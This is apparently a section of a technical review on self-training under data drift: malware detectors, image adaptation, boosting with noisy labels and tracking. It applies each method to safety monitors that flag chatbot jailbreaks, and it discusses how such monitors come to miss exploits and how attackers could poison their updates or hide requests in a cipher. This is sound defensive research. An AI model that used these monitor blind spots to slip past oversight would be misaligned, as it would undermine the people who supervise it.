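The best-known case of self-poisoning was first reported as a success. In *DroidEvolver*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) presented a detector of malicious Android apps that could update itself for years without human labels after the first batch. They trained it on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. Its F-measure was 95.27 per cent and fell by an average of only 1.06 per cent a year. In the fifth year, its F-measure was about ten times that of MaMaDroid, a leading rival.

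The F-measure, or F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and R is the true positive rate. A detector scores well only if both are high.

DroidEvolver uses five linear models that classify an app by the Android functions it calls. All five start from the same labelled apps, but each uses a different online learning algorithm, which adjusts the model after individual examples instead of retraining it from scratch. The designers expected the models to go out of date at different speeds, so that the ones still working well could correct the others.

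*DroidEvolver Self Evolving Android Malware Detection System (Seminar 4.2)* (2024), a set of seminar notes, explains how DroidEvolver finds outdated models among those it uses to detect malware. When a model gives a verdict on a new app, the system computes a "juvenilization indicator", which measures how similar the app is to a batch of apps to which that model gave the same verdict. If the app isn't similar enough to the batch, the system treats the model as ageing and leaves it out of the vote. The remaining "young" models take a weighted vote, and the system trains the ageing models on the result as if it were the correct label. It also adds newly introduced Android functions to the models' feature list.

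As described, the loop can miss a model's errors because the indicator compares each app with others that the model itself has labelled. Once a model has labelled a batch of new malware "harmless", the next sample of the same malware will resemble that batch, and the indicator will not flag the model as outdated. The vote will not help either if all five models make the same mistake, which is quite likely when they start from the same apps and use the same features.

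In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated DroidEvolver after removing several sources of bias. According to later work, one of these was an unrealistic mix of apps, about half of them malware. DroidEvolver's performance soon began to fall through self-poisoning, which Kan and colleagues traced to flaws in how the system produced its self-labels and trained on them. They also tested how well the update method tolerated different amounts of label noise, and recommended training only on labels that pass a quality check.

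Kan and colleagues' improved version, DroidEvolver++, keeps the five linear models but changes how they vote and how the system uses the labels. Each model has a buffer of recent apps, and the operator can set the buffer's ratio of malware to harmless apps. The system updates a model when that model's predictions on its buffer become too inconsistent. The researchers still thought self-labels were promising because people can label so few apps, but they warned that a badly designed update can have catastrophic effects.

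The improved version has not done well in other teams' tests. Alam and colleagues trained it on Android apps from 2019 and ran it on apps from 2020 and 2021, where it averaged an F1 of only 23.3 per cent. When they compared this with a run without updates, they found that the updates had lowered the score by 2.65 points, which implies that the frozen models scored about 26 per cent. Most of the failure in this test therefore came from linear models that performed poorly on the new apps, and self-poisoning added slightly to it. Self-labels don't explain the whole gap between 95 and 23 per cent, especially since the two tests used different apps.

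Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) found a more severe collapse when they compared *ADAPT*, a later self-training method, with other methods. One of these was an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from one example at a time. Trained on its own labels, it ended up flagging 91.8 per cent of the harmless files in a Windows dataset called EMBER. Its F1 was still 69.7 per cent, but about 53 per cent of the test files were malware, so a detector that flagged every file would score about 69 per cent. On a set of PDF files, the adaptive random forest instead missed 80 per cent of the malware and flagged almost no harmless files.

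The team had tuned the settings on a different Windows dataset rather than on EMBER, which may explain part of the first result. But an operator who relied only on self-labels would have the same problem, because new traffic arrives without the correct labels needed to choose new settings.

### Different rules for harmful and harmless labels

Alam's group at the Rochester Institute of Technology has made the main attempts to fix self-training for malware detection, MORPH and ADAPT. Both rely on the idea that the detector's two verdicts fail in different ways. Malware writers try to make their code look harmless, so many "harmless" verdicts with middling confidence are wrong. A "malware" verdict is often right even at low confidence, because developers of ordinary apps have no reason to make them look malicious.

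MORPH retrains a neural network once a month. It picks "malware" examples at random from those the network labelled with more than 60 per cent confidence, which lets in unfamiliar samples. It adds an equal number of "harmless" examples, choosing those with the highest confidence. Half of each training batch comes from the original data with correct labels. Compared with a network that never retrained, this improved the average F1 by 4.07 per cent on Android apps and 0.83 per cent on Windows files. Near the end of the 23 months of Android data, Alam and colleagues saw signs of slight self-poisoning, though it started much later than in DroidEvolver++.

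They also describe a limit that no choice of threshold can remove. Self-training can learn a new malware family only if the detector labels some of its samples correctly. The Windows dataset has about a hundred times as much malware each month as the Android one, so a new family usually arrives in many variations and the detector recognises a few of them. In the Android data, the detector often misses every sample of a new family, which leaves self-training no correct labels to learn from. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for the good jailbreak results, where each exploit appeared many times.

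ADAPT replaces MORPH's fixed rules with a confidence threshold for each verdict, which it adjusts every month:

new threshold = λ × μ + (1 − λ) × base threshold

μ is the detector's average confidence in its verdicts of that kind during the month, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the threshold follows it. If the base threshold for malware is 0.70, the average confidence is 0.80 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.75. When drift lowers the detector's confidence in its malware verdicts, the threshold falls too, so the new samples aren't all thrown away. On APIGraph, a dataset of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, the best base thresholds were between 0.96 and 0.98 for "harmless" and between 0.63 and 0.70 for "malware".

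The method also creates extra training examples by copying apps and replacing some of their features with values from other apps of the same class. It keeps a copy only if the current detector still gives it the original label. A second technique, mixup, blends pairs of apps and their labels. A blend of 70 per cent malware and 30 per cent harmless app gets the label 0.7, which teaches the detector to give intermediate scores to cases between the classes. In tests on APIGraph, this noticeably improved calibration.

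Alam and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured performance over the first six months of APIGraph test data. Using the strict "harmless" threshold for both verdicts raised a random forest's false negative rate from 26.6 to 31.2 per cent, because too little new malware got into the training set. Removing mixup raised a neural network's false negative rate from 21.4 to 27.8 per cent but made little difference to tree-based methods.

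The table gives the average F1 on all five datasets. The columns for ADAPT, no retraining and correct labels are all based on XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees. The "best earlier method" score is the highest among DroidEvolver++, the adaptive random forest and two other self-training methods, Insomnia and MORSE.

| Dataset | Never retrained | DroidEvolver++ | Best earlier method | ADAPT | Correct labels |
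|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android, 2019–2021) | 44.9 | 34.7 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android, 2012–2018) | 66.5 | 42.3 | 75.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 90.8 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 76.9 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 60.8 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

On every dataset, ADAPT beat a detector that never retrained. The four earlier methods, tested on five datasets each, scored lower than that unretrained detector in 17 of 20 cases. The comparison is a little unfair because the unretrained detector uses XGBoost. Of the four methods, only Insomnia does, alongside a neural network. MORSE uses a neural network, and on all five datasets it matched or beat a neural network that never retrained. So self-training doesn't always corrupt a malware detector, and much depends on how the method chooses and uses its labels.

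Even so, self-training helps least when there is little need for it, and it only partly corrects the worst drift. On Drebin, the dataset with the worst drift, ADAPT still missed 56.6 per cent of the malware, compared with 65.6 per cent for XGBoost without retraining and 41.2 per cent with correct labels. The jailbreak detector of Piet and colleagues started out far better, since nearly all its self-labels were right, whereas an unretrained detector on Drebin labels about two in three new malicious apps "harmless". This difference in the quality of the first detector probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of evidence.

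Among the labels ADAPT generated for itself on APIGraph, the share of wrong "malware" labels rose during the test, especially after four years. XGBoost's false positive rate averaged 2.26 per cent with ADAPT and 0.97 per cent without retraining. The neural network also learned from many wrong labels, but its false positive rate fell, perhaps because such networks tolerate noisy labels better when they also train on altered copies of the data.

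The assumption that harmless cases won't look harmful, because nobody has a reason to make them look that way, may not hold for chatbots. A novelist writing a murder scene or a nurse asking about overdoses may unintentionally write a prompt that resembles an attack. A monitor that trains on its own "harmful" labels, with a low threshold for assigning them, could then learn to block more and more of these users. Attackers may also write prompts to corrupt the updates. Alam and colleagues leave that problem open, but note that such poisoning could make the detector's wrong predictions persist.

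A few human labels can make a large difference. In another test on Drebin, XGBoost scored 62.5 per cent when people labelled 50 randomly chosen apps a month and 81.3 when they labelled the 50 the detector was least certain about. Adding ADAPT's self-labels for the other apps raised this only to 81.7. The 81.3 is higher than XGBoost's score in the main comparison with correct labels for every app, so the two tests probably differ in some other way, and only the gaps within each are informative. On APIGraph, self-labels raised the score from 88.7 to 89.4, reducing missed malware but doubling the false positive rate.

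### Going back to trusted labels

ADAPT normally keeps the original labelled data in every training set. Alam and colleagues also tested a version that discards this data after the first round and trains only on self-labels, as an operator might have to do if privacy rules or storage limits ruled out keeping old data. For the first 18 months on APIGraph, this version did slightly better than a detector that never retrained. Over the full five and a half years of the test, it averaged an F1 of 61.2 per cent, compared with 66.5 for the detector that never retrained and 73.2 for the version that kept the original data.

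This is stronger evidence of self-poisoning than the DroidEvolver example, because the apps and the type of model were the same in each case. It also shows that a short trial can mislead, since an operator who ended the trial after a year and a half would have concluded that training on self-labels alone was safe.

LFreeDA goes further and never trains on a label from an earlier round. Every month, a new network learns from the original labelled programs and the latest unlabelled ones. It learns to classify the labelled programs using features that don't reveal whether a program is old or new, so what it learns should apply to both. The network then labels the new programs, and the system drops any label with less than 95 per cent confidence, along with any sample that looks unusual for its class. A separate classifier, the detector, trains on the remaining labels and the original data. Bad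 labels in July will make August's detector less accurate, but they won't affect August's labels.

Li and Bertino tested this on Windows malware from March to December 2024. Each month, between 27 and 50 per cent of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The filters raised the accuracy of the self-labels from 79.8 to 88.2 per cent and kept 61 per cent of the samples. The best version of the final detector averaged 82 per cent accuracy. This was 7.6 to 12.6 percentage points higher than detectors that never adapted, and at most 4 points lower than detectors that had correct labels for all the new programs.

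These results are encouraging, but the test covered only five updates. The harmless programs had no dates and the team divided them at random, so the test did not imitate how harmless software changes over time. A monitor for a chatbot would have to follow changes in both harmful and harmless traffic. The method also needs plenty of data for each class. On the test with seven malware families, several of which had fewer than 60 new samples, the final detector was right only 52.9 per cent of the time, worse than an earlier method that used ten human labels per class.

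### Image models that adapt while in use

Research on image recognition supplies a second body of evidence. In continual test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its weights on the unlabelled images it is classifying, without stopping for a separate round of training. Many of these methods minimise the entropy of the model's predictions. If a model gives a probability of p to one of two classes, the entropy is

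H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Minimising H makes the model more confident in whichever answer it already favours, so it works much like training on self-labels. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a useless model that assigned every image to the same class with complete certainty would reach the lowest possible entropy.

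This can happen too gradually for a short test to detect. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a much longer test, using a stream of millions of images in which one kind of corruption, such as noise or blur, slowly gives way to another. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. The failures included methods designed specifically to prevent collapse.

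The team's remedy was to reset the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps and let it adapt again. This did as well as the best existing methods or better, even though each reset discards everything the model has learned since the last one. The resets follow a fixed schedule, so the procedure doesn't have to detect that the model is failing. Sangfor's guardrail, described earlier, is similarly retrained from the original base model in every round, although its labels don't come from the guardrail itself.

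How much harm a reset does depends on the kind of drift. In the image test, the underlying pictures stay similar despite the corruption, so the original model is never very far from what it needs to recognise. Chatbot traffic might keep moving away from the data that people first labelled. A monitor reset to its original weights would then have to adapt to all the accumulated change at once, and self-training worked badly under that condition on the rotated digits of Kumar and colleagues. An operator therefore has to choose between letting errors accumulate and losing the benefit of gradual adaptation, and the right interval between resets depends on how fast the traffic changes.

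A classifier can also learn from new traffic without treating its own verdicts as correct. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, use unlabelled data only to improve the features that a network computes, through a training task that needs no human labels. They then retrain the final layer on the original labelled data. On image datasets, adding this step to existing adaptation methods produced about as large a gain as those methods had achieved over a model with no adaptation. But the approach assumes that, in the right set of features, each class keeps looking the same while the proportions of the classes change. A jailbreak unlike any in the original data would break that assumption, and the monitor would not learn that it was harmful by retraining on the old labels.

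## The case for ensembles and boosting

If a monitor's mistakes can spread through its own training data, an obvious remedy is to run several monitors and train on their joint verdict. Suppose five monitors each miss 10 per cent of a new kind of jailbreak, independently of one another. A majority vote then misses 0.86 per cent, because at least three of the five must miss the same prompt. If all five miss the same prompts, the vote still misses 10 per cent. Ensemble methods are largely ways to keep the members different and to weight their votes. Most use correct labels for both, and they behave quite differently when those labels are unavailable.

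### Boosting with correct labels

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, combines simple classifiers that may each be only slightly better than guessing. In the version that Grabner, Leistner and Bischof (2008), in *Semi-Supervised On-line Boosting for Robust Tracking*, summarise, every training case starts with the same weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each round trains a new member on the weighted cases. The member's error e is the total weight of the cases it gets wrong, and its vote counts for

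α = ½ ln((1 − e) / e)

A member with an error of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, gets a vote of 0. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each misclassified case by exp(α) and the weight of each correctly classified case by exp(−α), and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1 again.

If ten prompts each have a weight of 0.1 and the first member gets two of them wrong, its error is 0.2, so α is ½ ln 4, or 0.693, and exp(α) is 2.

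| | Starting weight | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two errors | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Each of the eight correct verdicts | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |

The two errors now carry half of all the weight. A member's errors carry half the weight after every round, however large its error was, so the next member can't do well by repeating the same verdicts. If the two errors were copies of an unusual exploit, the next member would concentrate on that exploit. The finished ensemble multiplies each member's verdict (+1 for harmful, −1 for harmless) by that member's α, adds the results, and flags the prompt if the sum is positive.

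AdaBoost needs the whole training set at once. Online boosting, which Nikunj Oza and Stuart Russell introduced in 2001, passes each new example through a fixed sequence of ensemble members. The example's weight rises each time a member gets it wrong and falls each time one gets it right. Learn++.NSE, a later method for drifting data, trains a new member on each batch and weights all members by their errors, with recent errors counting most. An old member can therefore regain influence if old conditions return.

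### An ensemble built for drift

*Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) also adds and removes members as the data change. It starts with one member, whose weight is 1. When an example arrives, every member gives a verdict, and the algorithm halves the weight of each member that is wrong. The ensemble's answer is then the verdict with the greater total weight. Next, the algorithm rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and removes any member whose weight is below 0.01. A member falls below that threshold after making about seven more mistakes than the best member. If the ensemble's answer was wrong, the algorithm adds a new member with a weight of 1. Finally, every member trains on the example and its correct label. For large or noisy datasets, the operator can have the weights and membership change only once every so many examples.

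One of the tests used a standard artificial problem with 120 examples, in which the rule to be learned changes twice without warning. The rule is "small and red" for the first 40 examples, "green or circular" for the next 40, and "medium or large" for the last 40. By the end of each phase, the ensemble was almost as accurate as a classifier that started over at every change. A single classifier that learned from all the examples, old and new, did worst. Kolter and Maloof also ran the method on 26 datasets without drift, where it did no worse overall than a single classifier.

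The algorithm uses the correct label at every stage. The published version lowers the weights before it counts the votes, which requires the label to arrive with the example. A monitor would have to vote first, because most of its traffic never gets a label.

### The same methods with self-labels

Suppose the ten labels in the AdaBoost example come from last week's monitor, which mistakenly labelled one jailbreak "harmless". The first member of the new ensemble correctly flags that jailbreak, but AdaBoost counts this as one of the member's two errors and raises the jailbreak's weight to 0.25. A quarter of the next round's training weight therefore goes to teaching the next member that the jailbreak is harmless. If that member flags it anyway and agrees with the other nine labels, its error is 0.25, and the jailbreak's weight rises to 0.5 for the third round, compared with 0.1 in ordinary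 training.

Boosting amplifies an isolated wrong label by giving it more weight, because simple members tend to contradict it when the labels on similar prompts are right. But if last week's monitor labeled every copy of an exploit harmless, the members can learn that wrong label as easily as they could have learned the correct one. No member then contradicts the labels, so boosting moves its weight to other cases and leaves the systematic mistake uncorrected.

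Wrong labels can also give a less accurate member a larger vote. If two of the ten labels are wrong, a member that gives ten correct verdicts has a measured error of 0.2 and a vote of 0.693. A member that repeats both wrong labels and misjudges one of the other eight prompts makes three real mistakes, but it has a measured error of 0.1 and a vote of 1.10.

Dynamic weighted majority has the same weakness. The table shows an example in which five members start with equal weights and only one detects a new attack. It gives that member's share of the total voting weight as copies of the attack arrive, leaving out retraining and new members for simplicity.

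| Copies of the attack so far | With correct labels | With the vote as the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 67% | 3% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% (removed) |

The lone member outvotes the other four after three copies if the labels are correct, but with self-labels the algorithm penalises it for every correct verdict and removes it after seven copies. The weights then measure how often a member agrees with the majority, which is the same as accuracy only while the majority is right. Retraining would probably speed up its removal, because the lone member would also train on each copy with the label "harmless".

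The ensemble can't repair itself by adding members either. The algorithm adds one only when the ensemble's answer differs from the label, and with self-labels the two are always the same. Dynamic weighted majority starts with a single member, so it would never add a second and would become plain self-training, with all the risks described earlier.

Two of the malware detectors described earlier, DroidEvolver and the adaptive random forest, were ensembles that went wrong after training on their own votes. Neither used AdaBoost's weights, so they are weaker evidence against boosting.

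### Boosting and random label noise

Boosting has a further problem even when the wrong labels follow no pattern. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a large family of boosting methods can fail completely under the mildest kind of error, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η.

Every method in this family looks for the voting weights that minimize the sum of a penalty φ(m) over the training cases. The margin m is positive if the vote agrees with the label and negative if it disagrees, and its magnitude grows with the size of the vote. φ must be smooth and convex, fall as the margin rises, and approach 0 for large positive margins. Because φ is convex, the penalty for confidently disagreeing with a label keeps growing at least in proportion to the confidence. AdaBoost's penalty is exp(−m).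 *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists two other well-known methods in the family, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, whose penalties grow more slowly.

The theorem shows that for every such φ and every noise rate between 0 and one half, there is a small set of examples that the method could learn perfectly from clean labels, but on which it does no better than chance once the labels are noisy. Neither stopping training early nor a preset limit on the total voting weight prevents this.

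The proof needs only two members and four examples, all of which should get a positive verdict. The members give scores rather than votes, and γ is a small positive number.

| Example | First member's score | Second member's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Large margin" | 1 | 0 |
| "Penaliser" (two copies) | γ | −γ |
| "Puller" | γ | 5γ |

The first member alone gets all four right. If γ is 0.01 and one label in ten is flipped, each example has nine correct copies for every flipped one. Their combined penalty under AdaBoost at margin m is 9exp(−m) + exp(m), which is smallest when m is ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. On the large-margin example, m equals the first member's voting weight, so a weight much above 1.1 incurs a large penalty. But a weight of 1.1 gives the other examples margins of only 0.011. AdaBoost can reduce the total penalty by giving the second member a large weight, because this raises the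 puller's margin five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's.

The penalty is lowest at weights of about 1.1 and 10.4. Both penalisers then have a margin of about −0.09, so the ensemble misclassifies them. Its total penalty is 34.6, while any rule that classifies all four examples correctly has a penalty of at least 35.5. AdaBoost therefore misclassifies half the examples when it minimises its penalty.

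Long and Servedio also ran a larger version with 21 yes-or-no features, where a simple majority of the features always gives the right answer. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels, so the majority rule would have had a training error of about 10 per cent. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 per cent for AdaBoost, 30 for LogitBoost and 27 for MadaBoost. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) attributes LogitBoost's failure on this problem to its giving large weights to mislabelled copies of the easy cases and a small weight to each of the cases that ought to decide between the good rule and the bad one.

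The theorem shows that a bad dataset exists for each method and noise rate, but real traffic may not look like it, so it is less clear how much a monitor's operator should worry. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) also argues that the problem is the kind of rule the ensemble can express, not boosting or convex penalties. In the proof, the ensemble has to classify by a weighted sum of two scores, so it can only improve on one example at the expense of another. A decision tree could put each example in its own branch and follow the majority of the labels there, nine in ten of which are right. Mansour and colleagues show that a boosting method with the same penalties learns the right answers on this data if it builds trees, but fails if it builds weighted sums.

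This fits some of the malware results, since XGBoost is a boosting method that builds trees, and it generally gained from ADAPT's filtered self-labels. An ensemble of linear probes on a chatbot's activations may be more exposed, because it would be closer to the weighted sums in the proof.

### Limiting the weight of a doubtful label

Some methods, such as "smooth" boosting, limit the effect of noise by capping the share of the weight that any one case can take. Long and Servedio note that smooth boosting can tolerate even malicious errors, up to a rate that depends on γ. In the ten-prompt example, a cap of 0.15 would stop the mislabelled jailbreak's weight from reaching 0.25, let alone 0.5.

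BrownBoost goes further by dropping convexity, so a case that the ensemble keeps getting "wrong" eventually has little influence. *A more robust boosting algorithm* addresses the same problem. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments supporting the claim that BrownBoost withstands flipped labels, and describes a way to set its parameters automatically. Long and Servedio point out that other boosting methods, which build a branching structure, provably tolerate random noise at any rate below one half. Bagging is simpler: it trains each member on a random sample of the data and counts their votes equally. In Kolter and Maloof's review of earlier comparisons, boosting is generally more accurate than bagging, but bagging seems to withstand noise better.

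One drawback of these methods for a monitor is that they can't tell a wrong label from a surprising one. Suppose a reviewer confirms that a prompt resembling ordinary traffic is a new jailbreak. Because this label contradicts those of similar prompts, as a labelling error would, BrownBoost may stop trying to fit it, even though it is especially useful. An operator could avoid this by limiting the weight of self-labels but not human labels.

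The other drawback, which is harder to fix, is that all these methods rely on wrong labels being scattered among right ones, so that most labels on similar cases are still correct. A monitor that fails to recognise an exploit will often mislabel most copies of that exploit. The overall error rate may be 1 per cent while the rate for that exploit is 90 per cent. In that case, a noise-tolerant method will treat the 10 per cent of labels that are correct as the noise.

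### An anchor that never changes

Researchers in visual tracking met the same difficulty in the 2000s. A tracker follows an object through a video using a classifier that separates the object from its background. In each frame, it searches near the object's last position, labels the best-scoring patch as the object, and trains on that patch as a positive example and its surroundings as negative ones. This is self-training, with up to 25 updates a second. If a passer-by briefly covers the object, the tracker trains on the passer-by and may never return to the object. Leistner, Godec and colleagues (2010) add that slightly misaligned patches can build up into the same kind of drift, even if the tracker never loses the object.

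Grabner and colleagues combined online boosting with an anchor, a classifier that they trained on labelled data and then never updated. The anchor doesn't simply join the vote. It helps to decide which label and how much weight each new patch gets:

z = tanh(P) − tanh(H)

P is the anchor's score for the patch, and H is the combined score of the ensemble members that have already processed it. The function tanh squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1. The next member trains on a positive label if z is above 0 and a negative one if it is below, with the size of z as the weight. (The paper also gives z as sinh(P − H)/cosh(P), which is actually larger by a factor of cosh(H). The label is the same either way, but the weight isn't.)

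Applied to a monitor, with positive scores for "harmful", the rule would work like this:

| Anchor's score P | Ensemble's score H | z | What the next member learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.56 | "harmful", with a fairly large weight |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | nothing |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.20 | "harmless", with a small weight |
| −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.86 | "harmless", with a large weight |

Training pulls the ensemble's score on each case towards the anchor's score. This prevents the runaway confidence of ordinary self-training, because the labels pull the ensemble back whenever it becomes more confident than the anchor. But the last row is worrying, because the ensemble correctly flags a new attack and the rule strongly favours the anchor's score, which is only very slightly towards "harmless", perhaps because the anchor's training data included nothing similar.

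Grabner and colleagues compared trackers mainly by showing how they behaved in selected videos. In one, a tracker that trained on its own labels drifted off a motionless object in a dim scene within about an hour, while the anchored one stayed on it. When the team took an object out of view and brought it back, the anchored tracker found it again. In a test on faces, the anchored tracker also beat the anchor alone, the self-updating tracker alone and an equally weighted average of their scores. The anchored tracker could follow a face turned sideways, which the anchor hardly recognised.

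That last result seems to contradict the table because a tracker has an easier task than a monitor. A tracker only has to find the highest-scoring patch in the next frame, so the object can have a low score as long as everything nearby scores lower. A monitor has to judge each prompt separately, so a jailbreak that scores below the threshold gets through even if it is the highest-scoring prompt of the day.

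The method also requires the anchor to be "honest", Grabner and colleagues' word for being right whenever it is highly confident. Neural networks often fail this condition under drift, as Alam and colleagues found for malware. The anchor is also fixed, and Zeisl, Leistner and colleagues (2010) warn in *On-line Semi-supervised Multiple-Instance Boosting* that a fixed classifier may stop being valid after a short time when the data keep changing. For a monitor, an anchor is probably best at preserving what people have already labelled, such as last year's jailbreaks, and it has no information about attacks invented after the labelling.

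### Members that see different evidence

The opening calculation with five monitors assumed that their errors were unrelated. Copies of one model trained with different random seeds are unlikely to meet that assumption, since they learn from the same labels and features. Co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998, instead gives two ensemble members different evidence about the same case. Each labels the cases it is confident about, and the other trains on those labels.

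For a chatbot, one member could read only the prompt and the other only the reply. Suppose the prompt detector misses 10 per cent of the copies of an exploit because of their unusual wording, but the chatbot gives the same sorts of reply to those copies as to the rest. A reply detector trained on the prompt detector's labels then gets many similar replies, nine in ten of them labelled correctly, and can learn that all of them are harmful. The prompt detector could not have learned this from its own labels, because its mistakes all fall on prompts with the unusual wording. In effect, co-training turns one member's systematic errors into random noise for the other, which is much easier to average out.

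*GuardrailAgent*, which has separate detectors for prompts and replies, already uses part of this idea when it stores prompts whose replies reveal a missed jailbreak. A probe and a text classifier might also make a useful pair, although both may depend on the same wording. Co-training fails if an attacker can disguise both kinds of evidence at once, for instance by asking for the answer in the same cipher as the question. It also fails if neither member catches any copies of an exploit. Grabner and colleagues write that trackers which train one another on different features reduce drift somewhat but can't avoid it.

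Whether two members really differ is something an operator can measure. Abassi (2019), in *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification*, reviews several ways to do so, most of which start from four proportions. Let a be the share of cases that both members get right, d the share that both get wrong, and b and c the shares that only one of them gets right. The disagreement measure is b + c, the double-fault measure is d, and the Q statistic is

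Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q is 0 for unrelated errors and close to 1 when the members succeed and fail together. Take two monitors that each catch 90 per cent of harmful prompts. If their errors are unrelated, a is 0.81, b and c are 0.09 and d is 0.01, so Q is 0. If they share most of their errors, a might be 0.89, b and c 0.01 and d 0.09, which makes Q more than 0.99. Each monitor still catches 90 per cent of harmful prompts, but both miss the same prompt nine times as often.

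With only two possible verdicts, exactly one member is right whenever the two disagree, so the operator can measure b + c by comparing verdicts, without any labels. But the rate that matters for self-poisoning is the double-fault rate, and measuring it requires correct labels. A fall in disagreement could mean that both members have learned to recognise a new attack, or that both have learned to ignore it. Training every member on the same vote will tend to lower disagreement in either case, so an ensemble that updates this way may gradually lose the diversity that justified it.

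### Leaving out the disputed cases

An operator with several monitors can train only on the labels they agree about. To see what this achieves, take 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful, and monitors that each miss 10 per cent of the harmful prompts and flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The last column assumes that nine in ten of each monitor's errors are shared with the other. (These figures are invented too.)

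| | One monitor | Two monitors, unrelated errors | Two monitors, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept for training | 10,000 | 9,770 | 9,976 |
| Harmful prompts labelled "harmless" | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Harmless prompts labelled "harmful" | 98 | 1 | 88 |
| Disputed prompts left out | – | 230 | 24 |
| Harmful prompts among them | – | 36 | 4 |

The agreement rule helps only to the extent that the members make different errors. The number of wrong labels falls from 118 to 3 when their errors are unrelated, but only to 106 when they share errors. In the shared case, about a third of the prompts labelled "harmful" are still harmless, as they were with one monitor.

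Santner, Leistner and colleagues (2010), in *PROST*, tested an agreement rule on video. They argued that the anchored tracker of Grabner and colleagues adapted too slowly when an object's appearance changed fast, so they combined three trackers. One compares each frame with a picture of the object from the first frame and never updates. Another follows pixel motion between frames, so it adapts at once but can't recover after losing the object. The third is a random forest, which learns at a moderate speed. The system follows the motion tracker unless the forest confidently places the object somewhere else. The forest trains on a new frame only if its estimate of the object's position overlaps with that of at least one of the other two trackers.

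On six standard videos, this combination tracked the object correctly in 83.8 per cent of frames on average, compared with 41.0 per cent for an AdaBoost tracker that trained on its own output. This is probably the clearest measured success for an ensemble that updates without outside labels. Its members differ from one another far more than the monitors in most ensembles would, because one relies on motion, another on a fixed picture and the third on learned features.

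But MILTrack, a single learner, did nearly as well, reaching 80.0 per cent, though Santner and colleagues used its best run out of five on each video. It trains on a group of patches near the estimated position instead of assuming that one of them is exactly right. Much of the gain over AdaBoost may therefore come from handling doubtful labels more carefully, which doesn't require an ensemble.

Leaving out disputed cases also removes useful training examples. In the table's middle column, 36 of the 230 disputed prompts are harmful, or about 16 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of all traffic. The ensemble could learn most from these attacks, because one monitor has detected them and the other hasn't. Without them, the weaker monitor never catches up with the stronger one.

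It is better to have people label the cases where the classifier's confidence is low. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) describes human labels as a way to explore new parts of the data and self-labels as a way to exploit what the classifier has already learned. It notes that self-labels are free but have "no quality validation". Its framework requests human labels for low-confidence cases and uses the classifier's own labels for the rest. Gomes and colleagues describe an ensemble that selects cases for labeling by how much their labels would reduce the variance among its members.

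Besides the disputed cases, people would also need to check a few prompts that every member confidently calls harmless. In the middle column, both monitors pass two harmful prompts, and when they share errors they pass 18. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that a system which asks only about cases near its decision boundary may never detect changes elsewhere. For this reason, one of the strategies they build on adds some randomness to its choice of cases.

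### Setting the votes with audit labels

An operator who has some audit labels can use only those labels to set how much each ensemble member's vote counts, while the members go on training on self-labels. In the example with five members, the one that recognised the new attack needed three correct labels to outvote the others. Training on three examples would hardly change a large text classifier, but here the labels only have to change five vote weights. Dynamic weighted majority would also add a new member whenever the ensemble disagreed with an audit label, so the ensemble would not be limited to its original members.

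This seems the most promising way to combine ensembles with self-training, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kolter and Maloof supplied a correct label for every example, whereas a service might audit one prompt in a thousand, and few of those would be examples of a rare attack. The score also has to count missed attacks separately. If 2 per cent of audited prompts are harmful, a member that never flags anything is right 98 per cent of the time, and weighting votes by overall accuracy would give it a large vote.

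If all five members keep training on the ensemble's verdicts, the only one that detects the new attack may forget how to detect it before reviewers see three copies. An operator could guard against this by keeping several old versions of each member, or by training some members only on audit labels. Even then, if all five call a new exploit harmless, no set of positive voting weights will make the ensemble flag it. The ensemble will keep missing the exploit until someone labels a copy and a member trains on it.

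## The case for updating only after an outside check

A monitor that learns from its own verdicts needs outside labels to learn about exploits it misses, and so does an ensemble whose members all miss the same exploit. The argument for gated updates starts from this need. The monitor may propose an update, by collecting examples or even by training a replacement on its own labels, but the replacement goes live only if it passes a test on audit labels.

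The test labels have to come from outside because a test against the monitor's own labels favours replacements that copy its mistakes. The monitor in the first worked example misses 10 of 200 harmful prompts and flags 98 of 9,800 harmless ones. If an operator tests replacements against its verdicts, an exact copy scores 100 per cent, while a perfect monitor scores 98.92 per cent because it disagrees with all 108 mistakes. Against correct labels, the copy scores 98.92 per cent and the perfect monitor scores 100 per cent.

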